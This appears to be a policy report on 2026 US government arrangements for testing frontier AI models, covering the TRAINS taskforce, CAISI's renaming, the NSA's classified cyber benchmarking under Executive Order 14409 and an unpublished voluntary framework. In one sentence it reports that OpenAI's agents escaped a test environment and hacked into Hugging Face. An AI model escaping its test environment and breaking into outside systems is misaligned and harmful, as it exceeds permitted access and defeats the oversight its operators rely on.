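The Defense Department's relations with Anthropic broke down in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance would violate basic rights. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses and argued that a private supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do. It then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can shut a company out of defense work.

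Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation the department had made under a different law.

CAISI had a testing agreement with Anthropic throughout, and the two continued to work together. CAISI and the NSA had access to Mythos Preview in April, so part of the Defense Department was using an Anthropic model while the department defended the designation in court. CAISI was still using Anthropic's models for the GLM-5.2 assessment it finished in July.

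The two policies do not strictly contradict each other, because the designation concerns whether the military should rely on a supplier, while CAISI's tests measure what a model can do, whoever uses it. A government that distrusts a company has, if anything, more reason to examine its products. But the testing is voluntary. Anthropic could withdraw its cooperation, and a company in a similar dispute might hesitate to give models without safeguards to a taskforce that includes two parts of the Pentagon.

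### The third name, and the last word on TRAINS

CAISI became CAISSI at about the time of Trump's September order. Leong (2026) reported on the order in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* on 30 September, the same day NIST updated the center's careers page, which uses the new name. None of the six teams on that page was hiring.

This renaming changed much less than the first. NIST's description of CAISSI's duties is almost identical to Lutnick's from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". It keeps the instruction to coordinate evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence community.

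Neither that description nor the careers page mentions TRAINS, though the careers page refers to close partnerships with "the national security community". NIST's news list still includes the taskforce's founding notice, but none of the summaries of newer items mentions the group.

The latest dated official account of TRAINS at work is NIST's statement of 5 May 2026 on CAISI's new testing agreements. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed a section about those agreements from its website later that month without explanation. In June, Trump gave the NSA a classified testing role of its own through Executive Order 14409. NIST rarely mentioned the taskforce even when it was active, so its silence since the May statement is only weak evidence that the group has stopped working.

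## Has the NSA's own testing process overtaken the taskforce?

On paper, the NSA has overtaken TRAINS in one area, testing unreleased American models for hacking ability. Executive Order 14409 put the NSA director in charge of deciding which models are powerful enough in cyber operations to warrant early government access. NIST, which houses the unit that chairs the taskforce, became an adviser. TRAINS keeps its broader remit, and no public document closes it or transfers its work to the NSA.

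### What the order requires

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, three days before he rescinded Biden's memorandum. Under Section 3, the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary (acting through the NSA director) and the Homeland Security Secretary (acting through the CISA director) had 60 days to set up a testing system. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Secretary (acting through the NIST director). The order does not name CAISI or TRAINS.

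The three departments had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other defense officials. Read narrowly, that phrase covers only setting the threshold. Defense One and other observers take it to mean that the director also decides which models cross the threshold. The departments can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

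They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

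Section 3 also bars using its provisions to require a license or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service points out that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers don't participate, the definition is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

The government can still pressure companies in other ways. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the ban on licensing does not cover export controls, and that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. Later in June, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both off the market until the company had strengthened their security. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the episode might preview how regulation would work. If a company volunteers a model for testing, the government could use the results as evidence for restricting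 it.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official did not immediately say which measurements the government would use or how it would report the results.

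The next day, White House staff went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and the order does not require it to. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

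Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log their access. The review would involve various administration officials rather than a single agency. This is compatible with the NSA director's role in the order if the director designates the models and others help examine them, but the sources did not explain how the review relates to that role.

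By September, the companies involved were relying partly on memory because the White House had not let them scan or photograph the final document. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found that they still did not know who would review their models or exactly which models counted. One source said the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The final text also contained no process for publicly reporting incidents, an omission that mattered more after July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

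There is no documented link between the framework and TRAINS. The NSA and CISA, both founding members of the taskforce, helped design the framework, but the order gave them that job directly.

### How the two arrangements compare

| | TRAINS Taskforce | Process under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | NIST's testing unit (now CAISSI), a civilian body | NSA director makes the key determination; Treasury, the NSA and CISA build the process |
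| Risks covered | Nuclear and radiological, chemical and biological, cyber, critical infrastructure, conventional military | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Secrecy | Founding members and aims are public; methods and results mostly are not | Benchmarks are classified; the framework is unpublished |
| Access to models | No known access of its own; its chair has voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
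| Open-weight models | Its chair can download and test them | Outside the voluntary framework as of August 2026 |

The two may also receive different versions of a model. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI models with limited or absent guardrails, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. At the August meetings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testing such a model shows more accurately what customers will get, but the model's safeguards may hide what a determined attacker could get out of it. It is not publicly known whether the NSA can ask for a version without those safeguards.

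Excluding open-weight models leaves another gap, because attackers can use them too. The NSA could still benchmark these models, since the order does not limit benchmarking to closed ones. Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that the administration was considering bringing open models into the framework. For now, the published government assessments of open models come from NIST's unit.

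### Who tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks?

The order does not assign this work to anyone. Biden's memorandum did, but its replacement, NSPM-11, does not make any particular agency responsible for testing these three risks. NSPM-11 does provide for a classified annex, which might assign that responsibility.

Two other arrangements partly fill the gap. NIST still lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks that CAISI should focus on in its unclassified evaluations. The list omits nuclear weapons, but it is not exhaustive. The five-year agreement that the Energy and Commerce departments signed in 2024 covers all three risks. NSPM-11 does not mention this agreement, so it may still be in force.

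TRAINS's main advantage over the NSA's process is its nuclear and biological expertise. Its founding members include the nuclear weapons laboratories and the NIH, neither of which has a named role in section 3. In principle, the NSA could share a model with those specialists during the 30 days, because the order allows coordination with other agencies "as appropriate". But a model could be very useful to someone making a pathogen and still fall below a threshold based on hacking, in which case its developer would have no reason under the order to offer early access.

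### The pause in CAISI's public reports

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

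CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies, so the instruction did not necessarily affect TRAINS. Some officials complained that the order was giving work that CAISI already did to a new group. A White House spokeswoman answered only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

In a letter on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, called for CAISI to resume publishing its research on frontier models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe products. He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise," did not oppose its new role, and wanted it to work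 with CAISI.

The pause was short, or at least had exceptions. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, after the reported instruction, and NIST published CAISI's assessment of it on 17 July, two weeks before the order's deadline for the framework. The assessment also included hacking scores for Mythos Preview, one of the models whose possible misuse had reportedly caused the concern. Officials may have decided that the benefits of exposing a Chinese model's weaknesses outweighed the risk, or that results from public benchmarks revealed little. Under either explanation, CAISI might still not have been allowed to publish tests of unreleased American models.

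### Should the NSA lead?

The best argument for NSA leadership is the agency's knowledge of how real attacks work, much of it secret. NSPM-11 builds on this by directing the NSA's AI Security Center, together with other agencies, to form partnerships with willing companies. According to the White House, these partnerships may include joint red-teaming, sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and guarding against "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. A small civilian office could not easily offer all of this.

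There is also a good reason to keep the tests secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) opposes the NSA's role but accepts that classified benchmarks stop adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

Hickok objects to how much else becomes secret. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. Academics and smaller companies cannot learn where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Even a model's developers may not learn its score if they lack security clearances. Hickok would have preferred an order that built a public standard on CAISI's existing work.

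CAISI, which chairs the taskforce, has published methods and scores for others to check, so moving cyber testing to the NSA would reduce scrutiny if CAISI's reports stopped. Supporters of the NSA could reply that congressional committees can oversee classified programs and that TRAINS itself is not very open, but neither point would make up for the loss of those reports. The NSA could allow some scrutiny without revealing the test questions, for example by publishing how many models it had tested and how many had crossed the threshold.

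The NSA also wants to use the models it tests, which is a harder problem. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to every model and would "take advantage of that". He did not name any companies or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model, and Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the testing program was fully running. Trump encouraged the agency's interest in using AI in NSPM-11, which told national security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay".

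An agency in this position might play down a model's dangers to avoid losing a tool, and parts of the NSA did temporarily lose access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute. It might also exaggerate the dangers to keep a powerful hacking tool away from others for longer. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either. Evaluators also learn things from using a model that they can't learn from a fixed test, so experience as a user partly qualifies an agency to test models.

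The order offers some protection by making government access subject to requirements on confidentiality, "use" and nondisclosure. These could bar the NSA from using a model in its own operations if a company submitted it only for testing. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether they do. Kosiba promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complies with the law, but that does not address whether the NSA can judge a model impartially.

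The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. The paper's main criticism is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no independent expert to catch mistakes. The centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government, already have secure facilities, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

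The centers would be independent of the companies but less independent of the Pentagon, which already has contracts with the centers. They could catch a badly designed test, but might be reluctant to tell the Pentagon, an important customer, that it was wrong about a model. The federation acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money, and the added time could be a problem if the assessment has to be finished within 30 days.

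Its other proposal would give NIST more than an advisory role. NIST, consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access. This would be easier to adopt, because the criteria for a hospital network or power company would reveal nothing about the classified tests.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the cryptography request

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, and its members include the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries. The force had 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's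 responsibilities, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

Trump also told the group to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure organizations and civil society. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was missing from the project. The group could recommend changes to the testing system, but its announced tasks do not include testing models. The only publicly known link between the group and TRAINS is that the Defense Department is part of both.

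The NSA's influence was clearer in a dispute over cryptography that became public in early December. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had reported fast progress to the agency. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, VandeHei reported, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. The New York Times reported that the request to OpenAI and Anthropic came from the NSA, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

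VandeHei also reported that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, and likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The order gives the NSA no power to reject a model, so the companies may have agreed to hold the models back, or the agency may have relied on pressure from elsewhere in the government.

The companies did not fully accept the request on cryptography. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced extra safeguards and restrictions on access to their findings, but no pause. There is no documented sign that TRAINS was involved.
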